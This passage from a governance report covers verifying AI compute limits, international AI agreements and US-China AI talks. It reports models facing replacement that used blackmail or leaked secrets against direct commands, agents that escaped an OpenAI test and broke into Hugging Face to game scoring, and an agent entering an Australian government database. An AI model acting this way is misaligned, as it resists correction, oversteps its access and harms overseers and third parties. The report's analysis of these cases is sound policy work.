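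The most precise evidence would come from the chips themselves. During training, they would regularly save a coded fingerprint of the model's parameters. Inspectors could later choose a stretch of training, repeat it and see whether they got the same result. Such records would rule out a secret run if they accounted for everything the chips had done, but even a small gap could hide one. The data centre with 32,000 H100s can perform 10²⁶ operations in 90 days, so records that covered 99% of its work would leave room for a secret run of 10²⁴ operations.

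Repeating the training requires the developer's data and parameters, which are its most valuable secrets. One proposal is to do it on a neutral cluster that both sides trust. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, assessed 20 ways to monitor or control chips and found that inspections and simple power monitoring are ready now, but the methods a treaty needs most, including meters built into the chips and proof of training, are the least mature. Ansari cites an estimate that secure on-chip controls would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely, which would put them in general use between 2032 and 2034 if work began today. Harack (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, is more hopeful that workable methods exist, and argues that research now would make them cheaper and less of a security risk.

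Until then, governments can require owners to power down any chips that inspectors cannot adequately check. MIRI's agreement would require this, and inspectors would confirm that the chips stayed off. This would work with today's technology, but the owners would lose the use of their chips.

### People who know

A secret project also needs people, who could report it. Parshall expects each group of 16 chips to need about one visit a year from a technician, and electricians and building staff might notice the equipment too. If 100 people know about a run spread over 130 sites, and each has a 2% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 87%. If only five people know about a smaller run at two sites, the chance is 10%.

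Whistleblowers can explain what a project is for, which satellites and meters cannot show. They take great personal risks, and a treaty would need to offer them protection and perhaps money. The US Senate unanimously passed a bill in May to create a whistleblower programme against chip smuggling, according to NTD's *Senate Passes Legislation to Create Whistleblower Program to Stop Smuggling* (2026). A Chinese engineer who reported a state project to foreigners would be in much greater danger than an American who reported a smuggler to the authorities, so whistleblowing would probably produce more evidence from the US than from China.

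### What nuclear inspectors can teach

The IAEA tracks nuclear material through a country's declared facilities, using inventories, seals, cameras and inspections. It carries out about 3,000 checks a year at more than 1,300 facilities. For a long time it concentrated on what states had declared, which is partly why it failed to detect Iraq's secret weapons programme in the late 1980s. It has since used a much wider range of information about each country. An AI agency that watched only declared data centres could miss secret ones in the same way.

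Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, examined 24 of the agency's tools and asked whether each could have an equivalent for AI. She considered the technical difficulty, the need for cooperation between governments, who would support the tool and how soon it could start. She discusses three of them in detail:

- A database of public information, rated high. The IAEA's version gathers news, scientific papers and social media posts twice a day, and analysts check the results. Independent researchers could build one for AI without anyone's permission.
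- Voluntary reporting, rated medium. AI companies already publish descriptions of their new models, and could add incidents, compute use and the results of outside audits.
- Compulsory inventories of the hardware in each data centre, rated low, because no international body has the power to demand them.

These ratings are one researcher's judgement of what could happen soon. The inventories would be the most useful for verifying a limit on training, since a violator can keep its project out of the news and its voluntary reports. A treaty could also remove the main obstacle to the inventories by giving an agency the power it now lacks.

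Nuclear inspectors can also count centrifuges and detect traces of uranium. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) points out that AI capabilities have nothing equivalent to count or detect. Inspectors can count chips, however, so a cap on compute is easier to check than Plan A's ceiling on capability.

*How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, analysed 99 ways of checking compliance in 33 arms control treaties concluded between 1959 and 2015, using a database at Uppsala University. In treaties between two states, the parties used their own inspectors in 95% of cases. Under a 1987 treaty on nuclear missiles, for example, about 30 Americans lived next to a Soviet missile factory for 13 years and watched every truck that left. In treaties among many states, an international institution supplied the inspectors in 47.4% of cases,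 compared with 4.9% in two-party treaties.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues conclude that an AI treaty with many members would need its own inspectorate. The inspectorate would rely mainly on continuous monitoring of electricity, chip exports and cloud services, and send inspectors when something looked wrong. Hiring could be difficult, because international inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. An agreement that began with only the United States and China would more likely follow the two-party pattern. MIRI's proposed agreement does this by having inspectors from both countries approve training runs.

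The tenfold difference is uncertain. The percentages are consistent with 61 two-party checks, three of which used an institution, and 38 multilateral checks, 18 of which did. If one more of the two-party checks had used an institution, the ratio would have been about seven. Several checks often come from the same treaty, so they are not independent. The data also show what negotiators chose, not whether it worked. They cover only treaties that states concluded, so they cannot show how many others failed because states could not agree on inspections.

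### When inspectors find a violation

When whistleblowers exposed Iran's secret nuclear programme in the early 2000s, the IAEA sent inspectors, found that Iran had broken the Non-Proliferation Treaty and reported it to the UN Security Council. After sanctions and long negotiations, Iran agreed to limit its programme and accept extensive inspections in return for sanctions relief. That deal took effect in 2016, more than a decade after the discovery, and the United States left it in 2018. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites.

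The agency's evidence made the sanctions and the deal possible, but the process took years. An AI developer could finish a forbidden training run in 90 days. By the time governments agreed on a response, the model might be complete and its owner able to copy it.

The Security Council did much less about Syria. The IAEA reported the country to the council in 2011 for secretly building a reactor, which Israel had bombed in 2007, and the council took no action. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) suspended some of Syria's membership rights in 2021 after finding that it had broken the ban on those weapons. Wasil recounts that Russia used its position on the Security Council to block stronger measures. In 2024 the United States concluded that Russia itself had used chemical weapons in Ukraine, but the OPCW opened no official investigation.

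In such disputes, any OPCW member can request a "challenge inspection" of another, with inspectors setting out within 12 hours. No member has ever done so. Andersson Sundén and colleagues attribute this partly to politics, since states hesitate to accuse a country that a great power protects. They propose that unusual signs, such as a sudden jump in a site's power use, should automatically trigger an AI inspection, so that no government has to make an accusation.

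Automatic triggers would lead to more inspections, though false alarms could use up much of the inspectors' time and goodwill. The triggers would not make violations easier to punish, because the United States and China, the most likely violators of an AI treaty, could each veto punishment in the UN Security Council. Inspections would still be worthwhile, because they would warn the other side in time to abandon its own restraint or threaten retaliation.

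### AI agents that refuse to break a treaty

Some legal scholars would build compliance into the AI itself. *Treaty-Following AI* proposes that states deploy AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, only if the agents would refuse instructions that break a chosen treaty. For example, if two countries had agreed not to attack each other's power grids, a military agent would refuse an order to attack the other country's grid.

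Such agents could make inspections less intrusive, because a government that knew its rival's agents could not break the rules would not need to watch everything they did. The proposal would also deal with agents that break a treaty without orders because they expect their government to benefit. Other states could not tell whether the government had ordered the violation, and would probably assume that it had.

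It is doubtful whether developers can build agents this reliable. In tests, leading models facing replacement have used blackmail or leaked secrets, often against direct commands. Outsiders can also hijack agents by feeding them misleading instructions. Treaties are often vague, so an agent would need a way to interpret them. The proposal suggests either the normal international rules for interpreting treaties or special rules and a tribunal for each agreement. A government might still hesitate to equip its army with agents that could refuse a wartime order because of a disputed clause.

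The proposal also covers only agents that states deploy, while private companies develop nearly all frontier AI. A government could have people, or a different AI system, do what its treaty-following agents refused. To rule that out, its rivals would need access to its data centres to learn which systems it was running and whether anyone had altered them, an intrusion the agents were supposed to make unnecessary.

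## What states have agreed so far

No agreement between states yet limits how developers train AI, so none needs satellites or power meters to verify it. States have negotiated two treaties on AI in general, one at the Council of Europe and one that China promoted, but neither had entered into force by early November 2026. They have also set up a scientific panel and a discussion forum at the United Nations. Their other agreements are non-binding and come mostly from a series of summits that began in 2023.

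### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation with 46 member states, separate from the European Union. In May 2024 it adopted the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence. This was the first legally binding international treaty on AI, according to CAIDP's *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on artificial intelligence* (2024), and states outside Europe can join it.

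A party to the convention must ensure that its public authorities respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when they use AI. It must also have a system for identifying and reducing the risks of AI, and must consider banning uses that are incompatible with human rights. If the convention were in force for Norway and a welfare office there used a model to decide who loses a benefit, the government would have to give claimants enough information to challenge the decision and provide an authority they could complain to.

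The convention is much less useful against the dangers of frontier AI. It sets no limit on training compute, and it does not require developers to test whether a model can help design a pathogen or to protect the model from theft. Its general duty to manage risks could cover some of these dangers once a system is in use. But the convention mostly exempts research and development on systems that are not yet available, unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A company training a frontier model in its own data centre could often rely on that exemption, even if the model were already worth stealing or difficult to control.

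The rules are looser for private companies than for governments, except that a company working for a public authority has to meet the same standards as the authority. For other companies, each state must "address" the risks in a way that fits the treaty's purpose and declare how it will do so. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* records three different declarations. Norway will apply the convention's principles and obligations to private companies. Ukraine will take "other appropriate measures". The European Union will rely mainly on its own AI Act, so its ratification probably added little to what companies in the European market already had to do.

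A party need not apply the convention to activities that protect its national security, although those activities must still comply with international law. The convention does not cover national defence, so a government could join without changing how its army uses AI.

Each party must report on its compliance to a conference of all the parties within two years of joining and regularly after that. It must also have domestic bodies that oversee compliance. The conference can discuss problems and make recommendations, but it has no inspectors and cannot impose fines. Parties that disagree about the treaty are supposed to negotiate. A state that neglected its duties would risk criticism from other governments and perhaps lawsuits in its own courts.

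By late October 2026, 20 states and the European Union had signed the convention. Fifteen of the states are members of the Council of Europe, and the others are Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay. China has not signed. Only the European Union has ratified the convention, in May 2026. According to *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, the treaty needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members, and takes effect at least three months after the fifth. The European Union is not a member, so at least three of the four remaining ratifications must come from Council of Europe members. If four of those members ratified in December 2026, the treaty would take effect on 1 April 2027.

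The American signature means little for now, because the previous administration signed in September 2024 and the present one opposes international governance of AI. The convention could still enter into force without the United States, but it would then bind no state where developers train the leading models.

### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025. On 16 July 2026, 29 states signed its founding treaty in Shanghai, where the organization will have its headquarters. Eight more signed at the end of the month, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) and SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*. China's foreign ministry now counts 38 founding members.

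SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, lists 37 members. They include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan, South Africa, Kenya and Iran, but not the United States, India, Japan or any EU country. Georgia is the only member that has also signed the Council of Europe's convention. Together the members have about two-fifths of the world's people, although SESEC cites a Chinese estimate that they account for nearly half of both its people and its land. China is the only member with AI developers near the frontier.

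The treaty limits WAICO to civilian AI (Magliveras 2026). One of WAICO's four purposes is to address the risks of AI together, but most of its functions concern development: matching countries that need AI with those that can supply it, training people, encouraging open-source software and coordinating national rules and technical standards. When China ratified the treaty, its foreign ministry said WAICO would concentrate on practical cooperation and capacity building for the Global South. None of the listed functions involves inspecting developers or setting limits on frontier models.

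WAICO has two organs, a Council in which every member has a seat and a Secretariat that carries out the Council's decisions. The Council needs two-thirds of its members present and decides by consensus, but if every effort at consensus fails, a two-thirds majority of those present and voting is enough. With 38 members, 26 would have to attend, and 18 could then adopt a decision. China would have no formal veto, unlike the two founding members in MIRI's draft.

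Magliveras thinks WAICO could produce legally binding principles without negotiating another treaty. That seems optimistic, because WAICO's functions include coordinating rules but not imposing them. A member that disliked the principles could also leave on a year's notice. Even so, WAICO could influence safety through the standards it coordinates, especially in countries without their own AI rules. SESEC asks whether members will shape those standards or adopt China's.

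WAICO's members will pay annual contributions on a scale borrowed from the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for mail. Its Council may also accept money from companies and individuals, provided the money does not distort WAICO's purposes. An AI company could therefore help pay for training in countries where it hopes to sell its models, if the Council saw no conflict.

The treaty takes effect once three states have ratified it. China's legislature approved ratification on 6 November, according to Beijing Daily's *全国人民代表大会常务委员会关于批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》的决定* (2026). Three days later the foreign ministry said that China was the first to ratify, as 曹 and 孙 reported in *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织* (2026). WAICO then needed only two more ratifications and had 38 signatories, so it could soon exist in law. But if only three states had ratified, two of them could meet and take decisions without the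 third.

As Barrett's theory would suggest, the treaty attracted many signatures quickly, because it asks for so little and offers training, technology and a vote.

### The UN's scientific panel and Global Dialogue

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in August 2025. Both deal only with civilian AI. The panel reviews the evidence each year without recommending particular policies. In the dialogue, all 193 UN members can discuss this evidence with companies, researchers and campaigners.

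The panel has 40 members, chosen from more than 2,600 candidates, according to eWeek's *UN Scientists Warn AI Could Cause ‘Catastrophic Harm’*. They serve as individuals, not as government representatives. The General Assembly approved them in February 2026 by 117 votes to two, the Associated Press reported. The United States and Paraguay voted against. Yoshua Bengio, who also chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, leads the panel with Maria Ressa, a Philippine journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize.

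In its preliminary report of July 2026, the panel warned that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's capabilities (United Nations, 2026). It also found that no one can currently guarantee that AI won't cause catastrophic harm, according to eWeek's summary. The panel expects the benefits to go mostly to countries that already have strong institutions, skills and infrastructure, according to the digital-policy site CADE. Its first comprehensive report is due in 2027.

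The panel can also respond to events. In September it published a brief on AI agents that had escaped from an OpenAI test in July and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. The brief took about two months, whereas an IPCC assessment takes years. But the panel has no power to demand a company's records, so it depends on what companies and outside investigators disclose.

The dialogue held its first full session over two days in Geneva that July, after months of consultations on several continents. The co-chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia, published an 18-page summary on 8 September. It records where views converged, for example on protecting children from harm by AI, but is not binding. Joris de Mooij writes in *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (Center on International Cooperation, 2026) that including everyone makes the dialogue legitimate but also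 makes agreement on substance harder. The next session will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, and its co-chairs are expected to work towards "common understandings" on priority areas.

World leaders and their ministers mentioned AI in 128 of 194 speeches at the UN General Assembly's high-level week in late September, up from five speeches four years earlier, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). Speeches are a poor measure of what governments will accept, but the increase shows how quickly AI has become important to countries with no large AI industry.

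The Security Council also discussed frontier AI that week, at a ministerial meeting called by France. It was the council's first meeting devoted to the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control. France argued that the council should deal with AI because the technology makes it easier to obtain knowledge useful for cyber, biological and chemical attacks. On the same day, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had gained access to a government database of health statistics.

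Unlike the dialogue, the Security Council can adopt measures that bind every UN member, but it used the meeting only for a briefing. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, warned that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". China took the opposite position. The United States and China each have a veto, so the council is unlikely to impose rules on frontier AI while they disagree.

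### Summit promises from Bletchley to Delhi

Britain held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. In the Bletchley Declaration, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, recognised that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to keep meeting.

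Governments kept those two promises. The summit led to the *International AI Safety Report*, which Bengio's team has published twice in full, and further summits were held in Seoul, Paris and Delhi. The declaration did not oblige any country to regulate its AI developers.

The Seoul summit of May 2024 produced more specific promises. Sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese developer Zhipu, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. Each company agreed to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit, to define the level at which a severe risk would become intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below that level.

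Twelve of the 20 had published a framework by the end of 2025, according to a count by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Zhipu, now called Z.ai, was not among them. Its absence matters more than it did in 2024 because the company made the open-weight model that Epoch AI ranked strongest in cybersecurity in October 2026.

A published framework may also be weak. Each company chooses its own limits, decides whether it has reached them and can rewrite the document. In February 2026 *TIME* reported that Anthropic had dropped a pledge not to train a model unless it could guarantee in advance that its safety measures were adequate. The Seoul commitments have no procedure for objecting to such a change. Outsiders can compare the old and new texts and complain, but only because the companies promised to publish them.

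Governments did worse than the companies. In a separate statement at Seoul, 27 countries and the European Union said they would work on common thresholds for severe risks and have proposals ready before the Paris summit. China did not sign. The Paris declaration of February 2025 contained no such thresholds. About 60 countries endorsed it, including China and India, but the United States and Britain refused. Britain said the text had too little practical detail on global governance and did not properly address national security.

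By then the organisers had renamed the event the AI Action Summit, and investment and access to AI took up much of the programme. India held the AI Impact Summit in February 2026. More than 80 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed the Delhi declaration, but it relied on voluntary initiatives. Several AI companies promised to share aggregated data on how people use their products and to improve tests in more languages. These promises would make AI more useful in India and elsewhere, but they would do little to restrain developers of dangerous models.

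The number of countries endorsing the summit declarations roughly tripled from Bletchley to Delhi, while attention to catastrophic risk declined. The two trends probably have the same cause, because most countries that joined later have no frontier developers and care more about access to AI. American opposition to safety rules also made it easier to agree on other subjects.

### The Paris Call and the Bridgetown summit

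Frontier safety returned to the agenda on 9 November 2026, when six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The signatories promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to use outside testing "where appropriate", according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The Call sets no deadlines or common limit on risk.

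The promise to share alerts could be valuable after a summer in which AI agents attacked another company's systems. But each signatory can decide for itself when outside testing is appropriate, and nobody has the job of checking. The United States and China did not sign. Google and Meta did not sign either, although both had signed the commitments in Seoul.

Two weeks later Barbados hosted a Special Summit on AI Safety in Bridgetown. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that participants urged support for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control. They also wanted regional pools of AI chips, so that every country would have a basic amount of computing power. At the summit, Guterres called for a global framework within a year.

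The summit's formal product, the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity, mainly urges governments, companies, banks and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South. This investment matters for safety because a government without chips or trained staff cannot test the models its citizens use and has to trust what foreign developers tell it. The call creates no obligation to pay, so its effect will depend on donors.

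### What the safety institutes have tested together

Governments also agreed in Seoul to connect their AI safety institutes, the public bodies that study and test advanced models. Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States formed a network, which first met in San Francisco in November 2024. China is not a member. Kenya has since joined WAICO as well. In late 2025 the members dropped "safety" from the name and renamed the network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

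In their first joint exercise, the institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model, on general knowledge, invented answers and performance in several languages. They found that small differences in how each team ran a test could change the result. Two governments might therefore disagree about whether a model is dangerous partly because they tested it differently.

In a second exercise they tested two models in ten languages, including Farsi, Swahili and Telugu, with more than 6,000 translated prompts. The prompts sought help with violent and non-violent crime, breaches of privacy and copyright, and ways around a model's safeguards. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) reports that the models' safeguards were more reliable in some languages than in others. The same was true of the AI systems that the teams used to grade the answers, which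 sometimes disagreed with human reviewers. A developer that tests only in English could miss such weaknesses.

A third exercise tested AI agents. Singapore's institute led tests for fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain's led tests of cyberattack abilities. The teams again concentrated on how to run the tests. Countries need this work before they can rely on each other's results, but governments cannot learn from it whether the newest models are safe.

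In late 2024 the American and British AI safety institutes jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release, with both companies' agreement. They tested the models' biological, cyber and software-development abilities. The international network of AI safety institutes cannot require a company to hand over a model or delay its release, so a company that expected a bad result could keep the institutes out.

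### The agreements compared

| Agreement | Who is in | What members must do | Frontier safety | Who checks | What happens on breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention (not in force) | 20 states and the EU have signed; only the EU has ratified | Protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when AI is in use | Indirectly, through general risk management | National bodies and a conference of the parties | Criticism, negotiation, perhaps lawsuits at home |
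| WAICO (three ratifications needed) | 38 founding members; China was first to ratify | Pay contributions and cooperate on civilian AI | Named as a purpose, but with no specific duties | Nobody | No penalty for unsafe development |
| UN panel and Global Dialogue | 40 experts; all UN members | Nothing | The panel assesses it and states discuss it | Nobody | Nothing to breach |
| Bletchley, Paris and Delhi declarations | 28, about 60 and more than 80 countries | Nothing binding | Central at Bletchley, minor in Paris and Delhi | Nobody | Criticism |
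| Seoul company commitments | 20 companies | Publish a safety framework and follow it (voluntary) | Yes | Outside researchers, from published documents | Criticism |
| Paris Call | Six countries and ten companies | Allow outside tests "where appropriate" and share incident alerts (voluntary) | Yes | Nobody | Criticism |
| Bridgetown Call | Addressed to governments, companies and donors | Nothing binding; urges investment in the Global South | Participants discussed it, but the main request is for investment | Nobody | Nothing to breach |
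| Network of institutes | Nine countries and the EU at its founding | Cooperate on testing (voluntary) | Yes, mostly on methods | The institutes, if companies give them access | No power to delay a release |

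## Talks between Washington and Beijing, and the prospects of a wider treaty

The United States and China both stayed out of the Paris Call, and at the UN they disagree about whether the world should govern AI. But in 2026 they began to discuss AI's dangers with each other.

### From Geneva to Shenzhen

The two governments had held AI talks once before, in Geneva in May 2024, under President Joe Biden. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls that meeting a mismatch, because Washington sent technical experts while Beijing's team included political and foreign-policy officials. Later that year, Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed in Lima that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Geneva channel did not continue after the change of president, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. Xiao (2026),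 in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, finds it remarkable that the two leading AI powers then went more than two years without official talks.

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to resume talks on AI when they met in Beijing in May 2026 (Zhu, 2026, *Sino-US cooperation on AI on the table*). An analyst quoted in the Washington Examiner expected the first session to settle only basic terms, such as what counts as a frontier model (*US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*). The session took place in New York in September, as part of the eighth round of trade consultations (Global Times, 2026, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication*). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng led it. The Americans proposed alerts for AI incidents that threaten national security (Stan,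 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*).

Xi then made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. The two presidents agreed to hold a continuing dialogue about the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), which described the summit as lacking major breakthroughs.

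The next session of the dialogue was due in November. On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later neither government had announced a date, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November, but neither Bessent's account of their meeting nor the Chinese government's mentions a separate session or any exchange on testing. Either the November session did not happen on time, or the governments counted the presidents' conversation as the session.

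By Bessent's account, the Shenzhen meeting did produce an understanding that humans should be involved in military decisions made with AI.

### How the two governments describe their agreements

Each government published its own version of what the presidents had agreed in September. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. The American version of November's meeting comes from Bessent's CNBC interview, which AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports. The Chinese version is Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), on the Chinese government's website.

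| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the technology | "Super intelligence" (SI), which the White House says both presidents adopted | Artificial intelligence |
| Next session of the dialogue | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incident channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| Human control (Shenzhen) | Humans involved in any military decision, and no major operation without one | AI always under human control, with no mention of military decisions |

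The September versions differ mainly in the name. The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, not only for AI that far surpasses humans. That does little harm in a press release, but in a treaty, a government that wanted to avoid reporting an accident could argue that an "SI incident" had to involve a system that nobody has yet built.

The American and Chinese accounts of Shenzhen differ more seriously. Bessent described an agreement between the presidents, while Xinhua reported only that Xi had urged both countries to coordinate against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control. China may well accept the military understanding, but it has not committed to one in its published account.

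Bessent's wording is also loose. He spoke first of "any military decisions" and then of "major" operations. A rule covering any military decision would forbid a warship's defences from firing automatically at an incoming missile, even when a sailor would react too slowly, while a rule covering only major operations would probably allow it. A human could also be "involved" either by choosing each target or by approving a campaign once and leaving the rest to software. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side has explained how the understanding will work. An outside observer could see a strike but not who or what had approved it. Still, the understanding covers far more than the one in Lima, which dealt only with nuclear weapons.

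### What an incident channel needs

An incident channel lets one government warn another about an AI accident before the other discovers and misinterprets it. Governments could easily mistake AI-enabled cyber incidents for intentional escalation, according to a text published by Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre in Beijing. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that some have compared the channel to the Cold War's "red telephone". Washington and Moscow set up that hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis.

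If AI agents running on American servers attacked a Chinese power company, the American developer would first have to notice and tell its own government. An official in Washington would then decide whether the event was serious enough to report and, if so, send a message. An official in Beijing would have to understand it, alert the power grid's defenders and send back questions for Washington to answer. For this to work, the two governments need a definition of an incident, a threshold for reporting one, a contact on each side and a duty to answer.

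They have published none of these. According to an EconoTimes summary of his article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Christopher LaRoche argues that the two countries lack both shared criteria for sending a notice and a common understanding of how to respond to one.

The contacts would have to be on duty day and night and able to judge a technical report. So far trade officials have led the talks. Unlike the officials in Geneva, Bessent and He are senior enough to reach their presidents, but a dialogue held as part of the trade consultations could stop if those consultations broke down over tariffs.

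A duty to answer matters because governments tend to stop talking when they are angry. In February 2023, after an American fighter jet shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

The value of a warning also depends on how reliably each side sends one, because a missed report is more alarming when reports usually arrive. Suppose officials in Beijing initially see a 10% chance that Washington ordered the attack on the power company. If Washington promptly reports 80% of accidents, and would not disguise a deliberate attack as one, a report removes the suspicion. If no report arrives, the chance that Washington ordered the attack rises to 36%, since 0.1/(0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 0.36. If Washington normally reports 95% of accidents, it rises to 69%.

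A government that had ordered an attack could also claim it was an accident. If Beijing expected Washington to make this claim after any attack it ordered, a report would leave Beijing's suspicion at about 12%, slightly higher than before. A useful message therefore has to contain something the other side can check, such as the addresses of the machines involved and the time the agents started.

### Which accidents would count

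METR found that about 700 of OpenAI's agents took part in the July break-in at Hugging Face, and that they seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test was scored. According to EconoTimes, an OpenAI model had entered non-public parts of Australia's health statistics service in June, but OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records.

Here is how four possible definitions would apply to these cases:

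| An incident is... | Hugging Face | Australian statistics service |
|---|---|---|
| a threat to national security | Doubtful, because the target was a commercial platform | Perhaps for Australia |
| harm inside the other country | No, unless the agents damaged Chinese developers' models | No |
| an event the other government could mistake for an attack on it | Probably not | No |
| an AI system entering computers without authorisation | Yes | Yes |

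The first definition resembles the American proposal in New York. It leaves each government to judge what threatens national security, so a government that wanted to hide an accident could usually find a reason not to report it. The second and third definitions cover the accidents most likely to cause a conflict between the two countries. But they would leave China uninformed about a failure like the one in July, even though the same agents could have attacked a Chinese company.

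Only the fourth clearly covers both cases, but it needs a threshold, because it would also cover an agent that opened a single file it wasn't allowed to read. The governments could require a report when a system has left its developer's own network and either acted together with many others or kept going after the developer tried to stop it. The Hugging Face break-in would meet that test because many agents took part, but the Australian case probably would not.

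Washington would have good reasons to dislike the fourth definition, which would require it to tell its main rival about embarrassing failures at leading American companies. The details could also help Chinese intelligence. Kyle Chan of Brookings suggests starting with limited technical information that reveals nothing sensitive. A first notice could give the type of system, the networks it had reached and whether it was still running, without describing the model or the method of attack.

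Australia would have learned nothing from even a perfect channel between Washington and Beijing. The model entered Australia's system in June, and the prime minister disclosed this in late September.

### Dialogue, global governance and a one-year deadline

The American government wants to talk about the risks without sharing authority over them. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser who warned against letting dialogue "drift toward global governance", also rejected "a globalist scheme of control", Stan reported. The United States has asked the G20, a group of large economies, not to govern AI. In September Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Bessent told CNBC that a technological lead was the best defence against the "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were using.

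China has shown more support than the United States for both the bilateral talks and global rules. It called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026). Xi told Trump in September that their countries could "together guard against the misuse or malicious use of AI". China also supports a global framework at the UN and has founded the World AI Cooperation Organization. But none of this commits China to limit its own developers or admit foreign inspectors. As long as Washington refuses global governance, Beijing can support it without finding out what it would have to give up.

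Some Chinese experts are more cautious than their government. The newsletter aisafetychina quotes one who calls a "sweeping cooperation framework" with the United States "unrealistic". She recommends narrower work, such as joint exercises, shared terms and communication about incidents.

UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a global framework for frontier AI within a year. The next day, he told the Security Council that states should agree on common baselines for the technology, common ways to evaluate and verify its risks, and the necessary safeguards. He also wanted independent oversight and accountability for the companies, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). He asked for a legally binding agreement on lethal autonomous weapons, but for frontier AI he asked only for a "framework", which could be voluntary. His term ends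 on 31 December 2026, so his successor will have to persuade governments to meet the deadline.

### Developers who want to slow down

Pressure for an agreement has also come from within AI companies. The researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, accusing it and its competitors of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Dario Amodei have since called for stricter regulation of frontier AI. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei argued that such regulation would require cooperation between the United States and China, and warned that the United States must prevent China from becoming the dominant AI power.

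At first, Trump dismissed existential fears about AI as a "sick conspiracy" to give China an advantage, while China's leaders and state-backed media accused Amodei of "fearmongering" to help the United States. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* reports that the rhetoric has since cooled and that China in particular now seems keen to cooperate.

Beijing had some reason to be suspicious. Amodei was asking China to help slow the race while insisting that China must not win it, and in 2024 he had proposed a coalition that would restrict rivals' access to chips. The leading companies might also benefit from rules that smaller competitors could not afford to follow. But slower development would also reduce those companies' sales, and Coxon gave up his job. Their motives do not determine whether they are right about the danger.

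A call for a coordinated slowdown can still help. If the race is a trust dilemma, each government needs some reason to believe the other might hold back. An American developer that publicly accepts limits gives Beijing a little evidence that Washington could impose them, although only Washington can promise to do so.

### What a treaty would need in Washington and Beijing

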